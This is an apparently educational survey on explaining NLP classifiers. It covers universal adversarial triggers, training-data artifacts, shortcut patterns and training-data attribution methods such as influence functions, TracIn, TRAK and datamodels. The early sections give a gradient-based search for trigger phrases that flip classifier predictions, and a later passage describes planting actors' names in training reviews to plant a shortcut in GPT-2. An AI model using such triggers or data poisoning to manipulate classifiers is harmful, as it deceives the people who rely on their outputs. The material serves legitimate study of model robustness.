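Here t + x is the text x with the trigger t in front. For toy reviews that contain neither "bad" nor "mediocre", the average loss for "negative" is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Adding either word lowers the loss to 0.11, and adding any other word doesn't change it.

Testing every possible three-word phrase would take far too many model calls, so Wallace and colleagues use gradients to narrow the choice:

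1. Put a starting phrase, "the the the", in front of a batch of texts.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the target label's loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger word, averaged over the batch.
3. For every word w in the vocabulary, estimate how much the loss would change if w replaced the current word: (e(w) − e(current)) · g.
4. Run the classifier with the 20 most promising words in each position, from left to right, and keep the best.
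5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

Saturation is less of a problem here, because the gradient for "bad" is 0.7 instead of 0 in a review that contains neither of the toy classifier's words. The search needs access to one classifier's internals, but anyone can then try the finished trigger on other classifiers.

### What the first triggers did

Wallace and colleagues first attacked an LSTM that classified single sentences from film reviews. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive sentences cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative sentences cut it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Accuracy on positive sentences was lower with longer triggers, at 46% with one added word and 13% with ten.

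They also attacked three networks trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, each a premise followed by a hypothesis. The labels are "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise), "contradiction" and "neutral". Putting one trigger word before the hypothesis was enough to lower accuracy. The table shows the average fall, in percentage points, for the five most effective words. They searched for these words using only the first two networks.

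| Correct label | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, the DA network labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs "contradiction".

Not all of these changes are mistakes, because an added word can change which label is right. Putting "sad" in front of "A man is walking" adds a detail that the premise doesn't confirm, so "neutral" is a reasonable answer, and the DA network gave it for 94% of entailment pairs. Adding "nobody" produces a garbled sentence that a person might read as a denial. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that even "spaghetti", a word picked by hand, cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 19.6%. Entailment predictions seem fragile whatever word is added.

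The neutral pairs are better evidence of a fault. In the same experiments, the word "cat" cut accuracy on neutral pairs from 88.1% to 0.5% when the target label was "contradiction". Mentioning a cat doesn't contradict most premises, so the classifier must have learned this association from its training data.

### Tracing triggers to the training data

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) had already explained where such associations come from. The creators of SNLI showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many workers took shortcuts, writing false sentences by adding a negation or by saying that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" was probably common in false sentences because so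 many captions described dogs.

A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 67% of SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. No single word accounts for this accuracy. Each of the five words most typical of "contradiction" occurred in at most 3.2% of the contradiction hypotheses.

To find these words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

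PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

SNLI has three labels of about equal size. A word spread evenly over them has a PMI of 0, while a word that occurs only with "contradiction" has a PMI of ln 3, or 1.10. With raw counts, a word seen once would get the top score, so the researchers added 100 to every count. A word that occurs only in contradictions then scores 0.02 if it occurs three times and 1.04 if it occurs 3,000 times.

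Wallace and colleagues ranked all SNLI words by PMI with each label and checked where their triggers ranked. The ten words they list as triggers towards "contradiction" were all above the 97th percentile, and "nobody" ranked first. Triggers towards "entailment" ranked high less consistently, with "conspicuous" only at the 22nd percentile, but these triggers hardly worked.

They also ran the comparison in reverse, which is more convincing. They used words with high PMI for "contradiction" as triggers, without any search. "No", "tv" and "naked" each cut the DA network's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89% to below 4%. A developer with the training data can therefore find good candidates by counting words, then run the classifier to see which work.

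Training data written by language models has the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a few single words are enough to classify machine-written hypotheses, and that doing so is far easier than with SNLI hypotheses. Negation again marked contradictions. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that "There" indicated entailment in machine-written data but not in SNLI, possibly because the models copied it from examples in their prompts.

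### Rules that no added word can set off

Contradiction pairs held up so well, Wallace and colleagues suspected, because the networks predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A universal trigger can't exploit such a rule, because no fixed word appears in every premise, and adding a word that the premise lacks reduces the overlap.

A classifier that keeps the label "contradiction" may be right to do so, because adding a detail to a false statement usually leaves it false. The 2019 results don't distinguish between this more favourable explanation and the earlier one.

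Later work confirms that classifiers use overlap, but not that overlap explains this result. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. They kept ten patterns with a strong statistical link to a label in MultiNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI. They then had a language model rewrite texts to remove each pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured how far the probability of the linked label fell.

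Three of the ten patterns were versions of word overlap, and removing them lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, the largest effects among the ten. A search for universal triggers would have missed these shortcuts, as well as a link between long hypotheses and "neutral".

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that BERT used nine of the patterns and RoBERTa six. Both used negation in the hypothesis, and removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. "Nobody" had a much larger effect in 2019, but that test added a cue where it didn't belong, while this one removed a cue from a sensible sentence. Only BERT used the other three of the nine patterns, all linked to "contradiction", so a list of suspicious words from the data doesn't show which classifiers rely on them.

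The remaining pattern had the strongest link to a label in the data, but the test did not show that either classifier used it. This is only weak evidence that they ignore it. Removing the pattern still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, and it occurred in only 1% of contradiction pairs, which may be too few for a reliable result.

### When a trigger is also a fair reason

In their sentiment experiments, Wallace and colleagues used a published word list to exclude sentiment words from their trigger search. Arockiaraj and colleagues left them in, and their search returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive sentences from 91.0% to 8.6%. Just putting "bad bad bad" in front of the sentences cut it to 37.8%. Developers learn little from such triggers, since a sentiment classifier should treat "bad" as evidence of a negative review.

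The toy classifier can reasonably use "bad" as evidence, but the word shouldn't overrule everything else in the review. Because it does, the classifier also labels "not bad at all" negative, so "bad" still can't be dismissed entirely as a trigger. A successful trigger shows that a word can outweigh the other evidence. Whether the word should count at all depends on the task, and whoever writes a list of excluded words makes that judgement in advance.

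Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a stricter view. They argue that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry information about the label, because its effect depends on context. "Amazing" can appear in a sarcastic review, for example. By this standard, every link between one word and a label is an artifact, and a statistical test can detect it:

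z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

Here p is the share of the word's n occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is one third for SNLI. If half of a word's occurrences are in contradictions, z is 1.9 for a word with 30 occurrences and 19.4 for a word with 3,000. Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold to allow for testing 28,000 words, which works out at about 5, so only the word with 3,000 occurrences counts as an artifact. Without smoothing, PMI would be the same for both words.

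Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. If people discard half of the negative texts that contain "amazing", two thirds of the remaining texts with that word will be positive, however many they collect.

The test picks out common words that appear slightly more often with one label, such as "for" and "to" with "neutral", which PMI ranks low. These words are too weak to be universal triggers, but they still affect predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that had been trained on SNLI. The average probability of "entailment" was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 most weakly linked. The researchers acknowledge that a classifier may treat a word on its own differently from the same word in a sentence.

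Gardner and colleagues' standard suits a test of language understanding better than an everyday classifier. They say that words like "amazing" help if the goal is to label reviews accurately. A developer with that goal should worry about "fiennes" rather than "amazing".

Ravuru and Srivastava also treat sentiment words as part of the task. They tested 13 patterns made of such words on BERT classifiers for film reviews and found that none had a significant effect. Their test can't show, as they conclude, that the classifiers have learned to ignore these correlations, because each rewrite had to keep the sentiment and so could replace "bad" with another negative word. Replacing "bad" with "mediocre" leaves the toy classifier's probability at 0.9, although these are the only two words it uses. Their result shows that other words can have the same effect on the prediction, and it comes from a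 single training run on each dataset.

The same method had large effects on classifiers that detect toxic comments. Rewrites that removed the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 52 points for BERT and 51 for RoBERTa. A group's name is not a fair reason for that label. But the rewrites also removed other patterns, including insults such as "idiot", which are a fair reason, so part of the fall may come from removing the insults.

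### What nonsense triggers explain

"Zoning tapping fiennes" contains no obvious sentiment, and Wallace and colleagues did not trace it to the training data, though they did so for the SNLI triggers. They also found that searches from different starting points reached a similar loss, so many triggers work about equally well. The exact words are therefore a poor guide to how the classifier handles ordinary reviews. The trigger does show that three irrelevant words can make the classifier label a sentence of praise as negative.

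The words are also rare in the training data. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, calculated that each occurs 14 times on average, compared with 6,700 times for the words in normal inputs. With so few examples, how a classifier treats a word may depend mostly on chance during training.

A name can also push a text towards one label if the training data associates it with that label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify them. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. When just 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. At 1%, the classifier got every review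 wrong when the inserted name was associated with the wrong label. A few components in the later layers responded to the name and pushed towards a label before the model had processed the full review.

A sensible next step for a trigger like "fiennes" is to test each word separately and count the labels of the training reviews that contain it. If those labels lean strongly one way, that suggests an artifact that the developer can fix. Otherwise, the trigger is still a security problem, but it explains little about the classifier's predictions.

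Song and colleagues wanted triggers that people would be less likely to notice. They searched over the inputs to a sentence-generating network to keep the trigger close to normal English. The trigger "The accident forced the empty windows shut down" cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive sentences from 89.0% to 27.0%. An eight-word trigger from the 2019 method cut it to 15.5%, so natural wording made the attack somewhat weaker. People found the new triggers more natural than the old ones in 78% of comparisons. The triggers also worked on a BERT classifier not used in the search, lowering its accuracy by 14 points on positive sentences and 51 on negative ones.

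Natural triggers are a little easier to interpret. Critics use "forced" and "empty" to describe bad films, so the phrase may work partly because it carries some sentiment despite the researchers' word list. But a fluent trigger isn't always informative. Arockiaraj and colleagues also favoured grammatical phrases, and one of their best triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which is obviously negative.

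### Rewrites that should change nothing

Adding trigger words to a text may change its correct label. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) largely avoids this problem by looking for replacements that keep the meaning. The method translates a text into Portuguese or French and back to get paraphrases, and keeps those that change the classifier's prediction. It turns each change into a general rule, such as replacing "movie" with "film", and keeps only the rules that preserve the meaning at least 90% of the time. It then selects a short list of rules that covers as many errors as possible, for a person to check. The method needs only the classifier's outputs.

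For a simple sentiment classifier, replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of the predictions that had been correct, and replacing "is" with "was" changed 4%. These effects are far smaller than those of universal triggers. But nearly every changed prediction is a clear mistake on a sentence that a real reviewer might write, so developers who care about everyday accuracy may learn more from these replacements than from triggers.

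The rules can also show what a classifier fails to recognise. Replacing "bad" with "poor" in "a bad film" lowers the toy classifier's probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.2, because "poor" is not one of its two words. A trigger search would not find this fault, since adding "poor" to a review has no effect.

Developers can use the same rules to repair a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied 16 of them to the sentiment training data and retrained on the original and rewritten texts together. Errors on sentences changed by the rules fell from 12.6% to 3.4%, while the error rate on ordinary sentences stayed about the same.

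## Which training examples caused this prediction?

Counting labels helps only if a developer already has a suspicious word to look up, but methods that measure training-data influence can start from any prediction. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a BERT classifier that decides whether a sentence answers a question. The question asked what genre of music Lindisfarne play, and the sentence called them a folk-rock group. The training example that most supported the correct answer, "yes", asked about the genre of music at a nightclub and was also labelled "yes". The example that counted most against it asked which genre Madonna started out in and was labelled "no".

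Lists like this are easy to read, but several quite different calculations can produce them.

### Removing an example and retraining

The most direct calculation is leave-one-out retraining, which compares the outputs for a text x with and without one training example z:

effect of removing z = f(x, trained without z) − f(x, trained with z)

We can measure how one training review affected a prediction by deleting it and retraining the classifier, much as we can delete a word from the input to measure that word's effect. But each deleted review takes a full training run. Two runs on identical data can also produce noticeably different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. The effect of one review may be smaller than that difference, so a reliable answer could take several runs per review.

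As a simple example, suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, which estimates how often reviews containing "mediocre" are negative. The training data has five such reviews, four negative and one positive. Training sets θ to the value with the lowest average squared error. If a negative review counts as 1 and a positive one as 0, that value is the mean, 0.8.

Removing one negative review leaves a mean of 0.75, so the estimate falls by 0.05. Removing the positive review leaves a mean of 1, so the estimate rises by 0.20. The positive review has four times the effect because its label is 0.8 away from the estimate, while the negative labels are 0.2 away.

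### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates the effect of removing a training example, without retraining the model. It uses the influence function, which researchers in statistics used in the 1970s and 1980s to study how single data points affect a fitted model. The method gives one example slightly more weight and uses calculus to find how far the trained parameters would move.

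Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, R(θ) the average loss over all n training examples, and θ̂ the trained parameters, which minimise R. The gradients here are with respect to the model's parameters, not the embeddings of the input words.

1. Add a small weight ε to example z, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε · L(z, θ).
2. At the new minimum the gradient is zero: ∇R(θ) + ε · ∇L(z, θ) = 0.
3. Call the shift in the parameters Δ. For a small shift, the gradient of R changes by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of rates at which the gradient itself changes. The gradient of R was zero at θ̂, so HΔ + ε · ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.
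4. Solve for the shift: Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Each example has a weight of 1/n in R, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The shift is then (1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
6. Use the chain rule to turn the shift in parameters into a change in the output for text x:

change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

For the five reviews, the loss is (θ − y)², where y is the label. Its Hessian is 2, and its gradient is 2(θ − y), which is −0.4 for a negative review and 1.6 for the positive one. The output is θ itself, so the last step changes nothing.

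| Review removed | Change after retraining | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| One negative review | −0.05 | (1/5) · (−0.4/2) = −0.04 |
| The positive review | +0.20 | (1/5) · (1.6/2) = +0.16 |

Both estimates are a fifth too small because the formula uses the Hessian of all five reviews, including the removed one. Park and colleagues describe a refinement for logistic regression, the one-step Newton approximation, which divides the estimate by one minus the removed example's share of the curvature. The same correction here divides −0.04 by 0.8, which gives exactly −0.05. If 10,000 reviews contained "mediocre", the uncorrected estimate would be only 0.01% too small.

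Koh and Liang usually apply the last step to the loss on the text instead of the output, which adds another approximation. The squared error on a new negative review containing "mediocre" is 0.04. According to the influence function, removing the positive training review would lower this error by 0.064, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative. Retraining without that review lowers the error to exactly 0.

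Han and colleagues, who applied the method to BERT, also rescale the scores for each text to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rescaled scores still rank the training examples, but they no longer show how much the prediction would change.

### What the Hessian contributes

The Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains a parameter. Suppose a larger model is trained on 1,000 reviews. It estimates separate rates for "mediocre", which occurs in five reviews, and "film", which occurs in 500 others, and both rates are 0.8. The average loss has a curvature of 0.01 along the "mediocre" rate and 1 along the "film" rate. A negative review with either word has a gradient of −0.4, but removing one with "mediocre" lowers that word's rate by 0.04, while removing one with "film" lowers that word's rate by only 0.0004.

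Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made mistakes about many other children. For one of those mistakes, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The problem was not apparent from the model's weights, because 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child.

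The derivation assumes that training ends at a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural network training often stops before reaching a minimum, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or its inverse may give misleading results. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a small image network.

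Damping reduces the influence of some examples more than others. In the model with 1,000 reviews, a λ of 0.01 would double the curvature for "mediocre" and so halve the influence of the five reviews that contain it. The influence of the reviews with "film" would fall by only 1%. A large λ can therefore hide the rare examples that a developer most wants to find.

### Avoiding the inverse

The standard BERT model has about 110 million parameters, so its full Hessian would have about 12 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang never write it out. For each text x they first compute a single list of numbers,

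s = H⁻¹∇L(x, θ̂)

and then multiply s by the gradient of each training example. The difficult step therefore happens once per text, not once per training example. To find s, a program only needs to multiply H by various lists of numbers, and a variant of backpropagation can do each multiplication in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

One option is the conjugate gradient method, which finds s by solving an equivalent minimisation problem. Each of its steps goes through the whole training set. Koh and Liang found it much faster to sample one training example per step and repeat the update

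t ← v + (I − H)t

where v is the gradient for the text, I is the identity matrix, t starts at v and H comes from the sampled example. If v is 1 and the Hessian is the single number 0.5, t goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2, which is 1/0.5. The loss has to be scaled so that the curvature is at most 1, or the steps may not settle.

Han and colleagues used this sampling method on BERT in 2020. To keep the computation manageable, they trained only the output layer and the last four of BERT's 12 layers, and used 10,000 training examples. Scoring those examples for one typical test input still took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, so explaining 1,000 predictions would have taken about a week.

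More recent methods approximate the curvature once and reuse it for every text. The usual approach, described in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026), replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature, and adds damping. An approximation called K-FAC then ignores interactions between layers and estimates each layer's curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.

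A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, so its part of the full curvature matrix would have about 348 billion entries. K-FAC stores only two tables of 589,824 entries each. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions and corrects the curvature along each one.

### Dividing the score among the training examples

Representer points show how much of a label's current score comes from each training example. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the score splits exactly into such parts under one condition: training must include a penalty λ on the squared size of the last layer's weights, and must continue until the gradient for that layer is zero. Then

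score(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ (hᵢ · h), with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) · ∂L(zᵢ)/∂score(zᵢ)

Here h is the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer for text x, and hᵢ is the corresponding list for training example i. An example contributes a lot if the network represents it similarly to x and fits it badly. Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive contributions excitatory and those with negative contributions inhibitory.

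The inhibitory examples can explain a mistake. In one experiment, an image classifier mistook 12 photographs of antelopes for deer, and the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. Each showed an antelope but was labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. A developer could fix this by removing those images or allowing more than one label per image.

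The contributions add up exactly, but they don't measure the effect of removing an example. With λ = 0.25, the estimate from the five reviews shrinks from 0.8 to 0.64. Each negative review contributes +0.288 and the positive one −0.512, which add up to 0.64. But removing one negative review and retraining with the same penalty lowers the estimate by only 0.04. With λ = 0.01, each negative review contributes about +4.2 and the positive one about −15.8, and these large terms mostly cancel to give an estimate of 0.79. The contributions are still useful for ranking the examples, but their sizes mean little on their own.

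The main advantage of representer points is speed. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, scoring every training example took 0.10 seconds per test image after about seven seconds of preparation, compared with 267 seconds for the influence function. If a classifier was trained without the penalty, preparation means retraining its last layer to imitate its original outputs. However, as Madsen and colleagues point out, representer points depend only on the representation that reaches the final layer, while an influence function can take the whole network into account. Representer points therefore can't show which examples taught the network to represent two texts alike.

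### Adding up the training steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ideal version of TracIn, which scores training example z by adding up how much the loss on text x falls each time training uses z. If training uses one example at a time, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in loss on x over training. This resembles the completeness property of integrated gradients, and both methods build on the fundamental theorem of calculus.

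The ideal version is impractical because the developer would have to know x before training starts. But a training step with example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size, and so lowers the loss on x by about η∇L(x) · ∇L(z). Developers often save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, and can add up these products afterwards:

TracIn(z, x) = Σₖ ηₖ · ∇L(x, θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ)

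Here θₖ is the set of parameters at checkpoint k. The formula needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

For the five reviews, TracIn gives a different kind of answer from retraining. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and training uses the four negative reviews first and the positive one last. For a new negative review containing "mediocre", the first four steps lower the loss by 0.090, 0.058, 0.037 and 0.024, and the last step raises it by 0.090. Although the four negative reviews are interchangeable, the ideal version gives the first almost four times the score of the fourth, purely because of their order. The checkpoint version gives all four the same score because it compares all the examples at the same parameters. Garima and colleagues consider this, in a sense, an improvement on the ideal.

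They also argue that TracIn measures something more useful than leave-one-out does when the training set contains copies or near-copies. Removing one of ten copies of a review may change almost nothing, even though the ten together matter a great deal. Deleting single words had the same weakness when "mediocre" and "bad" could substitute for each other. TracIn gives every copy credit, which helps a developer who wants to know where a prediction came from, but not one who wants to know what deleting a particular review would do.

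The choice of checkpoints also matters. In a test on handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched a step-by-step calculation better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened out. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists reliance on selected checkpoints as a possible source of error.

TracIn also does not account for how later steps alter the effect of earlier ones. In the example with five reviews, skipping any one of the four negative reviews lowers the final estimate by the same 0.041, because later steps shrink the larger early movements. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that follow each change through to the end of training. These methods usually assume plain gradient descent, but most current models use AdamW, an algorithm that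 adjusts each step using averages of past gradients. The paper derives a version for AdamW, and its scores were closer to the real effects of skipping an example in all four of the paper's settings.

### Looking for similar examples

A simpler approach finds the training texts that the network represents most similarly to the text in question. Park and colleagues describe one version, which takes the dot product of the two texts' inputs to the last layer and makes the result negative if their labels differ. It needs one forward pass per text and no gradients.

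Similarity leaves out the loss on the training example and the curvature. If a network represented the five reviews only by the word "mediocre", they would all get scores of the same size, although removing the positive one has four times the effect. A review that was never in the training set could also get a high score. Similarity is therefore a reasonable way to find texts worth reading, but weak evidence that any of them caused the prediction.

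*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an even simpler comparison, BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same list for two classifiers that give a review opposite labels. It therefore can't explain why either classifier chose its label.

### Fitting a model to many retrainings

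LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a line to the results. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that datamodels apply the same technique to training examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, build one for a text x as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each containing, for instance, half of the examples.
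2. Train a new network on each subset and record its output for x.
3. Find the constant b and weights wᵢ for which b plus the weights of the examples in a subset best predicts the output, using the Lasso to set most of the weights to zero.

A weight measures an example's average effect across many possible training sets, whereas leave-one-out measures its effect on one. The weight therefore depends on the size of the subsets. When the model with five reviews trains on three at a time, each review has a larger effect because there are fewer others. The model's average estimate is 0.833 when a given negative review is present and 0.75 when it is absent. The difference is 0.083, compared with 0.05 when the review is left out of the full set. For the positive review, the averages are 0.667 and 1, a difference of 0.333 instead of 0.20.

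Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes the networks a training procedure tends to produce, not one particular network. If a deployed classifier made a mistake only because of its random initialization, the datamodel would not explain that mistake.

The method is also slow. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on subsets containing half of CIFAR-10. At their rate of 40,000 networks a day on eight processors, that takes about a week, even though the networks were small and each trained in 17 seconds. The same networks can be used for every test input, so explaining more predictions adds little computation.

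TRAK, the method behind the Lindisfarne example, is designed to produce similar scores from far fewer networks. It approximates each trained network as linear in its parameters, which turns the problem into a logistic regression where each example's features are its gradient. It then compresses each gradient with a random projection, from about 110 million numbers to 4,000 for BERT, while roughly preserving the gradients' inner products. Finally, it applies a simplified form of the one-step Newton formula and averages the results over several networks, each trained on a random half of the data.

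Park and colleagues note that, for a single network, TRAK amounts to an influence function with Gauss-Newton curvature. Its important addition is averaging over several training runs. This removes some of the random variation of a single run, but it also means that TRAK, like a datamodel, describes the training procedure more than it describes one finished classifier.

### How long an explanation takes

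Park and colleagues compared the running times on a BERT classifier with 50,000 training examples. The times cover the whole test set on one A100 processor and include any time spent training networks for TRAK, TracIn and datamodels.

| Method | Networks used | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | 20,000 | 122 days |
| Influence function with sampling | 1 | 12.5 days |
| TRAK | 10 | 10.7 hours |
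| TracIn | 1 | 4.7 hours |

Park and colleagues estimated that the influence function would take 12.5 days, even though they applied it only to the network's last layer. They based the estimate on a small sample of test inputs because the method repeats its slowest step for each input.

Most of the computation in TRAK and TracIn doesn't depend on which prediction a developer wants to explain. For TRAK, training each network and computing a compressed gradient for every text took 64 minutes. That is less than 0.08 seconds per training example, so preparing 10,000 examples should take under 13 minutes. Han and colleagues needed almost that long for a single test input, although on an older processor. After the preparation, each new input requires only its own gradient and 10,000 short multiplications.

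Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended this approach to much larger models, where storage becomes a problem. According to Heo and colleagues, the gradient for one training example takes 16 gigabytes in a model with 8 billion parameters, so 10,000 examples would need 160 terabytes. Their method keeps the most informative directions of each gradient and stores only a plus or minus sign for each direction, along with a few scaling factors. It used less than 16 kilobytes per example, or under 160 megabytes for all 10,000, and remained competitive with other compression methods that used over 100 times as much space.

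*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that processes examples 3.2 times as fast, on average, as the fastest competing library. It can handle models with up to 110 billion parameters on four processors. Much of the gain comes from choosing, for each layer and operation, whether to build the full gradient or work with the two smaller tables that produce it. This choice introduces no further approximation.

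Other researchers avoid parts of the calculation. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small encoder to reproduce a larger model's influence rankings, and the encoder processes examples 18 times as fast as the quickest comparable substitute. Because it learns from estimated rankings, it can add its own errors to theirs. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the Hessian with random sampling. It varies the parameters slightly around their trained values and measures how closely the losses on a training example and on the text in question move together.

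These newer results are for language models or image classifiers, so they don't directly update the ten-minute figure for BERT. The times from Park and colleagues suggest that a classifier of BERT's size would need several minutes of preparation and then probably less than a second for each new prediction. The main obstacle for such a classifier is now the accuracy of the scores rather than the time to compute them.

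## Do influence scores predict what happens when training data changes?

An influence score predicts the effect of deleting a training example, so researchers can check it by retraining the model without that example. They have tested scores this way on text classifiers, image classifiers and models that generate text. The scores did well in some tests and very badly in others.

### Deleting a thousand examples

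Han and colleagues ran the most direct test on text classifiers. They applied the influence function to two BERT classifiers, each trained on 10,000 examples. One classified film review sentences as positive or negative, with 89.6% accuracy on held-out sentences. The other decided whether one sentence follows from another, with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into a single label. Its accuracy was 84.6%. They explained predictions on 50 review sentences and on 30 sentence pairs from HANS, a test set designed to expose classifiers that rely on shortcuts such as word overlap.

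For each of these texts, they ranked the training examples by influence, deleted a tenth of them and retrained the classifier. They tried four different tenths and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the classifier's confidence in its prediction.

| 1,000 examples deleted | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the prediction | −6.00 ± 1.12 | −11.62 ± 2.09 |
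| Most opposed to it | +0.17 ± 0.50 | +2.01 ± 1.44 |
| Scores closest to zero | −1.30 ± 0.54 | +1.01 ± 0.97 |
| Random | −1.67 ± 0.54 | +0.13 ± 1.07 |

The supportive examples clearly mattered more than random ones, but the evidence for the opposing examples is weaker. In both tasks, deleting the opposing examples left confidence just under 2 points higher than deleting random examples did, which is not much more than the variation between seeds.

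Han and colleagues concluded that the influence function behaves "reasonably and reliably" for BERT. Their test supports this only for large groups of reviews. It can't show whether the top-ranked review had more effect than the one ranked 900th, which matters because people reading an explanation usually look at the first few.

The deleted examples' labels may also explain part of the fall. In an example from the paper, the four most supportive training pairs all have the predicted label, and the two most opposing pairs have the other label. If two labels are equally common and all 1,000 deleted examples have the same one, its share of the training set drops from 50% to 44%. That alone could make the classifier less likely to predict that label. Deleting 1,000 random examples with the predicted label would have been a fairer comparison.

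### Deleting one example

Influence scores have done much worse in tests on single examples, although most of these tests used image classifiers. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) took the 40 training images with the highest influence on a test image and retrained briefly without each one in turn. They compared the predicted effects with the real ones using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

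For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for a somewhat larger one and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a deep network. For a more typical image from the CIFAR-10 dataset, ResNet-50's correlation was 0.09.

Basu and colleagues partly blame curvature. The influence function extrapolates from the loss surface right around the trained parameters, and in their small networks that surface curved more sharply as they added layers. The penalty on large weights used in training also mattered. In one small network, the correlation was 0.97 with the penalty and 0.51 without it, but some of the CIFAR-10 networks did better without it.

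The retraining results may themselves be unreliable. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, the correlations were below 0.15. But when the researchers trained the same network for two more passes through all the images, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image. The researchers suggest testing groups of examples instead, which is a point in favour of Han and colleagues' design.

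Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that the scores are accurate estimates of something other than retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a training example z and a trained network with parameters θ̂, it is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) · Σᵢ D(θ, θ̂; zᵢ) − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ̂‖²

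The first term measures how far the predictions on the training examples have moved from the current ones. The second favors a higher loss on z, which pushes the network to unlearn that example. The third, in which λ is the damping, keeps the parameters close to their current values. Retraining instead fits the network to the correct labels of the remaining examples, and may end up with very different parameters.

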